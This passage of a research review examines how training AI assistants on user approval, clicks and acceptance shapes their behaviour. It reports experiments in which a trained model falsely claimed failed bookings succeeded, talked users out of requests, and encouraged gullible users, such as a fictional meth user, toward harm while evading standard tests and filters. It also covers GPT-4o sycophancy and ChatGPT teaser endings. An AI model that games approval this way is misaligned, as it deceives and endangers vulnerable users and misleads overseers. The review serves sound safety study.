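The model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In most settings a second copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. (GPT-4o-mini took this role in action advice, where Llama was not realistic enough.)

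In each round of training, the current model held 160 conversations per environment. The researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations in each environment as if they had received a thumbs-up, and the ten worst-rated as if they had received a thumbs-down. Before the next round, they updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They stopped when the ratings levelled off. In the booking and action-advice settings, a conversation had two turns and its score averaged the ratings of both, so the first reply could be rewarded for how the user felt after the second.

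At the start, the model behaved acceptably except in some cases of action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

Two of the settings come close to steering. In action advice, the assistant's reply affected whether the user took up a habit such as smoking or gambling, and users who did so had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This met all three conditions for an incentive, although Williams and colleagues concede that harmful choices turning out so well is unrealistic. In the booking setting, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A user who gives up the trip no longer wants the ticket that the assistant couldn't book. This resembles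 the pushy closing in Owen's case, but the researchers counted how often the assistant tried it, not how often the user dropped the request.

The training also did not change what the simulated users valued. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour feedback "gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in a person. Their model mostly exploited weaknesses the users already had.

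### Targeting a susceptible minority

People who talk to a chatbot about a drinking problem are unlikely to all want encouragement to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded honest advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement. Each conversation began with notes on the user's history and character, labelled "AI Memory". For the susceptible minority, the notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

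Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of tests of a model trained with 10% susceptible users, a fictional man named Pedro has gone three days without methamphetamine and is struggling to stay awake at work. The model told him to take a small dose to get through the week when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance. When the notes instead described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, the model praised him for three days without the drug and offered to look for alternatives.

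The model also learned to target susceptible users from cues less obvious than the word "gullible". In another version, susceptible users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue, and the model learned to target them even faster. In a further version, the model had no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so it could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

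Standard tests detected little of this behaviour. Scores for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often barely changed after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. This makes sense because general tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

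Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy conversations and political questions, the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline cases that passed the filter.

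The most relevant failure occurred in the booking setting. Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. It still let many of these conversations through, perhaps because asking a user about the weather looks harmless by itself.

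The simulated error message may have made this outcome more likely, because it also included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. Changing the subject is a natural response to that instruction. But the message was the same with and without the filter, so it can't explain why filtering shifted the model from lying to dissuasion.

### What later experiments confirmed and disputed

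The 2024 results came from a few models and one main training method, and later results are less uniform. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a population in which half the users were susceptible. As in the 2024 work, they measured the assistant's replies, specifically how much more harmful these were towards susceptible users than towards others.

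Selective harm appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. In therapy talk, larger models exploited susceptible users much less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). In action advice and political questions, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72, respectively). Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the model's role as a therapist and to how openly the prompt identifies susceptible users. The therapy prompts stated users' character traits explicitly. In the other two settings, the model had to infer susceptibility from how a person wrote, which larger models are probably better at.

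They also found that a model could earn high ratings safely, for instance by adjusting its tone or personalising its advice. The incentive to manipulate is much weaker when honest help scores nearly as well. The training method also matters. Williams and colleagues used KTO and picked the extremes from 160 conversations, so one unusual harmful reply with a high rating could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model that almost never produced a harmful reply had little chance to learn from one. Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to emerge whatever the method. This result counts against that, although each of these runs used only 600 prompts, and longer training might find the rarer strategies.

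*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) tests the targeting claim directly. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give emotional support, using a simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation as the reward. They varied, from 0 to 50%, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged half of these posters to be at fault.

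Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model still distinguished people who were at fault from those who were not, but it endorsed both groups more readily. The figure rose almost as much for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who did not (13 points).

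This pattern differs from the one in 2024, seemingly because the model had different information about users. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model learned to target validation-seekers. It endorsed them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was harsher than before on at-fault posters with other goals. Without that information, it could only lower its standards for everyone. In the one run that gave each type of user a meaningless tag, the model did not learn to target. That seems to conflict with the favourite-colour result, but the run was odd in other ways and doesn't settle the question.

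The two experiments suggest that the information an assistant has about users determines which of them are harmed by approval training. An assistant with persistent memory has far more of this information than one that starts each conversation without any. Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that standard sycophancy tests can miss the change. They too measured only what the assistant wrote. A poster who is told that they did nothing wrong may be less likely to ask for help with an apology, but the experiment did not test this.

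### Approval from real users

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

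OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May, it explained more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

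The usual checks before release looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It had measured users' approval through ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Neither account reports what users came to believe, whether they acted on the advice or what they asked for afterwards.

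OpenAI had seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly. It also called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. The episode is therefore good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer about a model, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up training alone caused the behaviour.

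One proposed remedy was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should discourage replies that people like now and regret later. But a long-term score, like the month-later subscription label described earlier, could also strengthen the incentive to steer users.

Meta ran a controlled test with real users, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. They then used its predictions as one of three rewards for a chat assistant, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested versions that gave the predictions different weights on at least a million prompts each. With a moderate weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness scores fell by 4%. With a larger weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness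 scores fell by 16%.

The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and it began saying goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes ended conversations for no reason. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, so the training rewarded farewells. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

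Training on approval can produce an assistant that makes fewer suggestions. It did so in this case because the signal came at the end of conversations. Han and colleagues mention other signals a developer could use, including whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. Those would probably favour more follow-up questions.

Some developers already optimise for continued use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. Training scored only the final reply in a conversation, but the developers tested each new version for a week on how regularly people used it and how much. Version 14 increased regularity of use by 8.8% and amount of use by 11.2%. The developers also changed their reinforcement learning method because the new one produced more engagement in these tests. They were selecting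 models by later use, as in the earlier retention example. The published results cover engagement, so they don't show whether people also began to ask for different things.

### Would real people respond like simulated ones?

The most harmful behaviour in these experiments came from training on simulated users, who may be easier to please and manipulate than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 human participants on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback. Assistants also succeeded more often with them than with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies in which simulated users were more predictable and cooperative than real ones.

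Generous ratings alone would not produce these results, because KTO and GRPO both compare replies with one another, so adding two points to every rating would change nothing. The results depend on simulated users preferring a harmful reply to an honest one. Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to do this. They therefore assumed that some users are susceptible and tested whether a model would learn to find and exploit them. Their experiments can't show how many real people would reward encouragement to use drugs. The 2% result makes that number less important, but real people's ratings are sparser and more erratic than simulated users' ratings, which would make a small group harder to find.

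The cooperativeness of simulated users is a more serious problem for studying steering. An assistant may talk a simulated traveller out of a booking much more easily than a real person with a wedding to attend. Simulated conversations also end before a real traveller would arrive at the airport and discover that the ticket doesn't exist.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports a case in which training raised predicted approval more than real approval. A reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, an unusually high figure. But when real users tried version 12, usage fell by 2.9%.

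Still, the evidence from people points in the same general direction. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), which Williams and colleagues cite, found that training on human judgements taught models to mislead evaluators on factual and coding questions. GPT-4o and Meta's assistant also became more pleasing in ways their developers had not intended. These effects are milder than encouraging a man to take methamphetamine, and none involves targeting a vulnerable minority. They support the claim that training on approval makes replies more pleasing but somewhat less honest or useful. They don't show whether it changes what people request.

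Williams and colleagues did not test real users because repeated deployment would be costly and, in settings like theirs, possibly unethical. Those objections apply much less to studying ordinary requests. Han and colleagues already had at least a million prompts for each version of their assistant, and sorted them by purpose, such as role-playing or relationship support. They used the categories to see where hearts had increased, but they might also have been able to check whether people who talked to the more heavily trained versions began to ask for different things.

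## Do suggested questions and closing offers change what users ask?

When a user clicks a suggested question, the assistant's software wrote the user's next instruction. Some companies now train models to write suggestions that people will click, which directly rewards a model for what its users ask next. This work uses the behaviour of real customers, unlike most of the training experiments described so far.

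### How three companies train on clicks

Three papers describe systems in which a language model reads the conversation and writes a short list of messages the user might send next. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the AI assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu. *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for Cici, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a third, from Alibaba. All three teams want to raise the click rate, the share of times users click on what they are shown.

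| | Baidu (July 2025) | ByteDance (August 2025) | Alibaba (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 3 questions, or about 8 edits in creative writing | 3 questions | 3 questions |
| Click data | 14 days of logs | 950,000 pairs of clicked and ignored suggestions | Historical logs |
| Reward | Predicted clicks, with extra training for variety | Learned preference score, plus rules and quality scores | Quality rules and predicted clicks, plus variety |
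| Gain in click rate | 70% for questions and 31% for edits, over a model fine-tuned without click data | 34% over a prompted model | 48% over a prompted model, 17% over a fine-tuned one |
| Quality result | GPT-4o's relevance score for questions rose from 81 to 95 | 80 more useful suggestions across 100 test conversations | Reviewers preferred its lists more often than the prompted model's (net score +0.44) |

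Baidu's model also receives the user's age and interests, and questions that other people asked in similar sessions. In a sample prompt, a 35-year-old who likes fitness asks how intermittent fasting affects metabolism. The sample output suggests asking whether fasting improves insulin sensitivity, which methods are best for beginners and how to preserve muscle. These are reasonable follow-ups, but two of the three assume the person is going to fast, though they never said so.

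Raw clicks are poor training data. People click the first suggestion more often just because it comes first, and someone who clicks nothing may simply have finished. When Min and colleagues applied three preference-training methods directly to clicked and ignored questions, the click rate fell by 1.4% to 1.7%. They did much better by training a small model to predict clicks, partly from each suggestion's position, and using its predictions as the reward. For each conversation, they sampled several lists of suggestions and added up the predicted clicks in each. They chose the list with the most predicted clicks among those with enough variety as the preferred output, and one with unusually few as the rejected output. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. Training on 1,000 examples produced most of the gain,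 raising clicks by 64%.

Yin and colleagues handled position differently. They kept only cases in which the user had skipped an earlier suggestion and clicked a later one. Their reward model then learned two numbers for each suggestion, an average score μ and an uncertainty σ. It estimates the probability that users prefer suggestion A to suggestion B as

sigmoid( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + (π/8)(σ_A² + σ_B²)) )

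where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The greater the uncertainty about either suggestion, the closer the estimate is to 50%. In the reinforcement learning step, which used GRPO, suggestions earned more if they had a high average and a low uncertainty. The reward also covered length, language, variety and safety, and it penalised text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. Without that penalty, the model sometimes produced malformed strings that scored well, and the quality gain fell from 80 points to 40.

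Liu and colleagues limit the influence of clicks more strictly. A suggestion's score is 0.4 times its predicted click probability, plus 0.6 if another language model judges that it passes every quality rule. A suggestion that fails a rule scores at most 0.4 and one that passes them all scores at least 0.6, so a high click probability can't lift a failing suggestion above a passing one. How much this protects users depends on the rules. The published examples cover awkward wording, the wrong language, outdated content and irrelevance, but none covers suggestions that would divert the user from something more important.

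Training on clicks also tends to make suggestions more alike. When Min and colleagues used ordinary DPO on predicted clicks, the click rate for questions rose by 60%, but GPT-4o's score for variety fell from 86 to 66. They restored variety by adding training pairs of lists that had similar predicted clicks but differed in variety. Their full method also got more clicks.

Alibaba's system measures variety by what the user might be trying to do, so "How to learn Python" and "Python tutorials" count as the same intent. A language model works out the likely intents in advance and people check them. For each intent, the reward is

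1 − Πₖ(1 − mₖ)

where mₖ is the estimated probability that suggestion k matches the intent. Once one suggestion covers an intent well, another on the same subject adds little. The system then averages over all the intents, giving rare ones the same weight as common ones. In tests, the share of intents covered rose from 27% with the prompted model to 91%. A list like this leaves more of the choice to the user. Owen saw only one button, and a list built to cover his likely intents would probably have included the letter to his landlord.

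The click gains are measured against different baselines, so they can't be used to tell which system is best. They are also relative, so a gain of 48% could mean a rise from about 2% to 3% or from about 20% to 30%. Alibaba treats the actual rates as commercially sensitive. The ByteDance and Alibaba teams ran week-long tests on live traffic. Min and colleagues also report live A/B tests, but they don't give the duration or the number of users.

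### What a click can teach

A click reward usually covers a single turn. In the notation used earlier, the model's output aₜ is now a list of possible messages, and its click reward is

1{gₜ₊₁ ∈ aₜ}

which is 1 if the next instruction comes from the list and 0 otherwise. Per-request credit removed the incentive to push Owen towards flats because it ignored the reward from later requests. It can't help here, because the model earns its reward for the next request itself. If click training makes a model more likely to show a question that replaces what the user would have asked, that is steering as defined earlier, even if the user is pleased with the result.

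One advantage of a single-turn reward is that it doesn't depend on how well the assistant later performs the task, so clicks alone don't teach the suggestion model to prefer tasks that are easy to finish. ByteDance adds a preference of that kind by hand, through a quality standard that rejects any suggestion the assistant could not carry out, such as a request for a video it can't generate. This is sensible because it keeps users from clicking a suggestion and getting a refusal. But it also limits the list to things the assistant can do, even though a user's best next step is sometimes to leave the app and phone someone.

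Clicks contain information about what people find useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the click reward from training, human reviewers liked the suggestions less. At ByteDance, the click rate and the quality score rose together at every stage of training. If the training had taught only tricks for getting clicks, we would expect quality to fall as clicks rose. These results suggest that at least part of the gain in clicks comes from anticipating users' needs better. But the reviewers judged whether a suggestion was useful in context, so they could easily approve a good suggestion that diverted the user from a better plan.

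Clicks also depend on how suggestions are presented. Yin and colleagues found that users prefer some suggestions over others that mean much the same thing but are phrased slightly differently. Wording and position can both change which message a user sends, even when the user's needs stay the same.

The reward model also becomes less accurate at predicting what users click as training proceeds. ByteDance's reward model picked the clicked suggestion in about 67% of ordinary pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 59% on suggestions from a newer model, which the team had trained on outputs that scored well.

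### Anticipated needs and created demand

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people are in Owen's position. Without any button, 300 of them would ask for help with a letter to the landlord and 50 would ask about cheaper flats. A letter button gets 120 clicks, all from people who would have asked for a letter anyway, so it only saves them some typing. A flats button gets 150 clicks, 30 from people who would have asked about flats anyway and 120 from people who would have asked for something else or stopped there. Requests about flats rise from 50 to 170. A reward based on clicks can't separate saving people typing from changing what they ask for. The flats button earns the higher reward, 15% to 12%, and would do so even if all 150 people had been about to type the same request themselves.

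Created demand can be good for users. Some of those 120 people may never have considered moving and may be delighted with the idea. To find out how many such people there are, a developer would have to hide the suggestions from a random group of users and compare what both groups ask, including the messages they type themselves. None of the three papers reports such a group. Their live tests compare one way of writing suggestions with another, so a higher click rate shows that people preferred the new suggestions, but not what they would have asked without any.

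The three teams also do not report whether the answer to a clicked question helped, or whether users returned to what they had originally wanted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for engagement and do not directly measure satisfaction or task success. They also did not test how covering a wider range of intents affects longer conversations. Measuring what users do later could fill part of this gap. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI began to rank plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other tools, by whether people keep using them after installation. This would be harder for suggested questions, because users may need to ask a good question only once.

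People's unaided questions are also more varied than these systems allow for. Shen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions*, analysed successive questions to Adobe's assistant for business customers. More than 35% were unrelated to earlier questions in the session, while 30% expanded on the topic and 11% followed up on the assistant's reply. The researchers then designed suggestions only for the last two types, understandably, since a change of subject is hard to predict. But someone who was about to change the subject stays on the old one if they click such a suggestion. Baidu's relevance score has a similar bias, since it gives full marks only to suggestions close to the original question in both topic and intent.

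The data can also reinforce itself. Yin and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle" in which better models generate better data for the next round of training. Baidu's system draws on logs of what users asked in the same session, and Min and colleagues do not say whether these logs separate typed questions from clicked ones. If the logs mix the two, a popular suggestion will look like a question that many people ask unprompted, and the system will show it more often. This would be a form of the auto-induced distributional shift that Krueger and colleagues studied in news recommenders.

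Clicks may also understate how much suggestions influence people. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants wrote with an AI that offered suggestions while they worked. The more often it suggested a topic, the more often that topic appeared in their writing, even in the parts they wrote themselves. Participants felt in control, but they also described elaborating on the AI's ideas and using its suggestions as cues. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because the topics would partly match anyway if the AI based its suggestions on what people had already written. Together with the participants' accounts, though, it suggests that the AI also influenced the text they wrote themselves.

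Writing an essay is different from asking an assistant for help, but the same thing could easily happen with suggested questions. Owen might ignore the button about flats, but seeing it might prompt him to type a question about the cost of moving. Someone looking only at the click log would conclude that the suggestion had failed.

### ChatGPT's teaser endings

A closing offer can work like a button, since the user only has to answer "yes". In March 2026, ChatGPT users began to complain about closing offers that hinted at valuable information and then withheld it. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion from 7 March. One user had asked about wolf cuts, a shaggy hairstyle, and the reply ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" stylists make that can ruin the cut. Other endings promised a "life changing hack" or a method that all fashion photographers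 use. Some users said the promised information never came or did not exist. Within two days, people had posted several guides to stopping the teasers with custom instructions.

An ordinary offer, such as "I can also draft the letter," states what the user would get, while a teaser leaves out what the user needs to know to decide whether to continue. If the stylists' mistake was important, it belonged in the original answer. A user who replies "yes" may therefore only be asking for the rest of that answer, but in the logs the reply looks like interest in a new question.

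It isn't clear how well such phrasing works. In *The clickbait paradox* (November 2026), Vijaykumar showed 203 adults mock social media posts. They found clickbait-style posts less credible, especially when the posts were true, and said they were less likely to like, comment on or share them. These were stated intentions about posts, and people may well answer a chatbot's teaser even if they dislike it. But if the loss of credibility carries over to chatbots, teasers would reduce trust most in accurate answers.

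On 16 March, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, its model for quick everyday answers, that "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing". Its examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". A reviewer reported in TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) that the difference was visible the next day.

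The release note gives no cause, and OpenAI did not respond when MediaCat UK asked for comment. MediaCat UK offered two guesses. The new GPT-5.4 was meant to handle longer conversations, which might have led it to encourage them, or people in testing might have replied more often to teasers, which led the model to produce more. The second guess would be steering, but the article has no evidence for it. OpenAI has also said that it is not trying to maximise time spent with ChatGPT, in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*.

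### Did a system prompt cause the teasers?

A *system prompt* is text that a developer puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Changing it can alter a product overnight without changing the weights. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post by a researcher who was about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such a change caused the teasers.

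The researcher asked OpenAI's GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?" 450 times without a system prompt. The question had often produced teasers in ChatGPT, but none of these replies contained one. The researcher then tried a random selection of questions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of user requests, on eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those 864 runs also produced no teasers, after the researcher corrected the automatic judge's misclassification of three replies.

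The timing also suggests that a system prompt caused the teasers. They seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once and disappeared from all of them at about the same time. The researcher could still produce them on the website on 16 March but not on 17 March. Training is unlikely to produce the same behavior in several models on the same day, but a change to a shared prompt could.

These results are good evidence that the models don't habitually use teasers in every setting. If even 1% of replies to the yard question had contained a teaser, 450 runs would almost certainly have produced at least one. Prompts can also control how replies end. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, a user tried the custom instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions", which had no effect. A blunter instruction telling ChatGPT never to end a response by asking a question worked.

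But the post does not report the most direct test, which would be to add ChatGPT's system prompt to the same models and see whether the teasers return. Without that test, other differences between the website and the bare models could also explain the teasers, such as memory, earlier messages or the exact model version. The researcher also calls the evidence about timing speculative, because it is based on when people began posting complaints.

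A change to the model itself could have contributed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, announced an update meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" in conversation, and the Reddit discussion followed four days later. A model trained to avoid dead ends might well go too far and add teasers. But that would not easily explain the teasers in other models. OpenAI's note of 16 March mentions only GPT-5.3 Instant and is consistent with either a new prompt or new weights.

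A prompt can also bring out a tendency that training created. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI also found that a reward used to train the personality had favoured replies with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. As such mentions increased in training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

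Unlike the goblins, the teasers never turned up without the prompt in more than 1,300 runs, so a system prompt remains the most likely immediate cause of the teasers. But the researcher acknowledges that training may still have made the models quick to respond to it with teasers.

Even if the prompt was entirely responsible, it would still be unclear why OpenAI chose that wording. Developers can compare prompts in A/B tests, just as they compare versions of a model. If a company keeps the prompt that gets more replies, it selects for teasers without changing the model's weights, as in the earlier example of choosing between versions by retention. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, and the teasers could just as easily have been a side effect of an instruction to be more helpful.

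The same 864 runs also show how often each model made a plain offer of related extra work, again with no system prompt.

| Model | Runs | Replies with a plain offer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
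| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

A system prompt can't explain the differences here. Some of the smaller ones could be chance, especially for the Claude models with few runs, but a gap between 6% and 71% must come mostly from the models themselves, presumably from their training. The test can't show which part of training is responsible. Developers may have included closing offers in the example replies that the models learned to imitate, or raters may have preferred replies that ended with one. An engagement reward could also produce closing offers, although the reward that Han and colleagues built from heart emojis roughly halved follow-up questions. OpenAI has since deliberately reduced closing offers in at least one model, and it promises fewer unnecessary follow-up questions in its release note for GPT-5.5 Instant.

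Plain offers attracted far less attention than the teasers, but they probably affect more requests. They are common, they often help, and accepting one takes a single word. The test measured how often models made these offers, but not how often users accepted them or what users would have asked for otherwise.

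## What do agents learn when an accepted proposal counts as success?

A suggested question appears in a conversation the user has already started. An agent that proposes tasks must also decide whether to interrupt the user, so its training must reward silence as well as proposals. The simplest approach counts a proposal as a success if the user accepts it, and silence as a success if the user needed nothing.

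### Needs that users don't put into words

A good reason to train agents to make proposals is that people often don't know what to ask for. In their survey of the field, *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that users may not notice a need or express it in time. Suppose Owen's lease limits how much his rent can rise each year, and he has forgotten the clause. An agent with access to the lease could propose checking a rent increase against the limit. Owen already wanted a lower rent and would have asked for the check if he had remembered the clause, so the proposal changes his next request but not his aim.

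Experiments show that agents can do worse when users leave out details. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote precise descriptions of software faults as vague requests and asked agents to find the code that needed changing. An agent that could not ask questions scored 64.5 out of 100 on the precise requests and 44.1 on the vague ones. An agent trained to ask questions scored 56.3 on the vague ones.

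*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who wants to change the size of boots in a pending order but can't supply the order number or email address. One agent asked for these details sixteen times and never made the change. A trained version of the same model looked up the account from the customer's name and postcode, found the order and made the change.

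In both cases the user had stated a goal, so the researchers could check whether the agent's initiative had helped achieve it. When a user mentions something in passing without stating a goal, as Owen did with his rent, a developer needs some other sign that a proposal was welcome.

### Training a judge of proposals

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, designed an agent that follows events on a user's computer, such as keystrokes, web pages and incoming email. After each event it proposes a task or does nothing. If Pₜ is the proposal, ∅ means no proposal, and Nₜ is 1 when the user needs help and 0 otherwise, the reward is

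Rₜ = 1 if the user accepts Pₜ, or if Pₜ = ∅ and Nₜ = 0; otherwise Rₜ = 0

Silence therefore earns full reward when the user needs nothing, and no reward when the user needs help.

To estimate what users would accept, Lu and colleagues showed three annotators a record of events with five candidate proposals. The annotators accepted or rejected each one, or rejected them all if the events implied no task. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict the majority verdict, and it matched people's verdicts about 92% of the time on 120 test entries. Models without this training accepted far too much. GPT-4o accepted every unneeded proposal in the test and also accepted the agent's silence in nearly every case where the user needed help, so an agent trained on its verdicts would have been rewarded for almost anything.

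The researchers also recorded that a user needed help whenever the annotators accepted any of the candidate proposals. If the annotators expected Owen to welcome a search for flats, he would count as needing help even if he had never thought of moving. This reward can't distinguish a proposal that reveals an existing need from one that creates a new one. The annotators also gave their verdicts before any agent had done the work, so they were judging how promising a proposal looked.

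Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 6,790 simulated events and tested them on 233 events from real computer use. The judge rejected about 50% of the trained models' proposals, compared with 62% and 56% before training. The models still tended to offer as much help as possible.

Two further tests show how easily the acceptance figure can change, even without training. When GPT-4o could offer up to three tasks and needed only one to be acceptable, its rejection rate fell from 52% to 36%. The extra tasks gave it more chances to be right, but no better information about the user. When it instead received the judge's feedback on a draft proposal, its rejection rate fell to 45%, but the share of needs it caught fell from 98% to 57%. Models that received such feedback often made no proposal.

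In November 2026, *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues) used the same judge to test a system that stores a user's intentions and waits for the right moment to act on them. The paper counted a proposal or a silence as correct if the judge accepted it and as an error if the judge rejected it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system missed 6% of needs, compared with 88% for the same model without memory. But across the three models in the main results, the judge rejected 38% to 42% of the system's proposals.

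Their system also turns the judge's verdicts into written guidance for later decisions, so an agent can adapt to the judge without changes to its weights. Any bias in the original labels can therefore affect agents that Lu and colleagues did not help build.

### Cursor's training on live users

In September 2025 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a new version of Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The company trained the model on users' acceptances and rejections (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so there is plenty of data.

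In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company can make the model interrupt more or less often by changing the two reward values. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to show further ones elsewhere in the code.

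This kind of training needs responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects responses and updates the model in rounds of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If people did the same amount of coding, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main gain was that they saw fewer unwanted suggestions. That is an improvement, because unwanted suggestions break a programmer's concentration, but it doesn't mean that the model found more ways to help.

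Cognition, which makes a rival editor, warns in *Windsurf Tab v2* against reading too much into acceptance rates. A developer can raise the rate by showing only the safest predictions, but this produces a "Captain Obvious" model that rarely suggests anything. Cognition instead kept the frequency of predictions constant and tried to increase the amount of code in them. It also found that some users called a model "too aggressive" while others called the same model "not bold enough", so it now lets each user choose how aggressive the model is, whereas Cursor applies a single 25% threshold to everyone.

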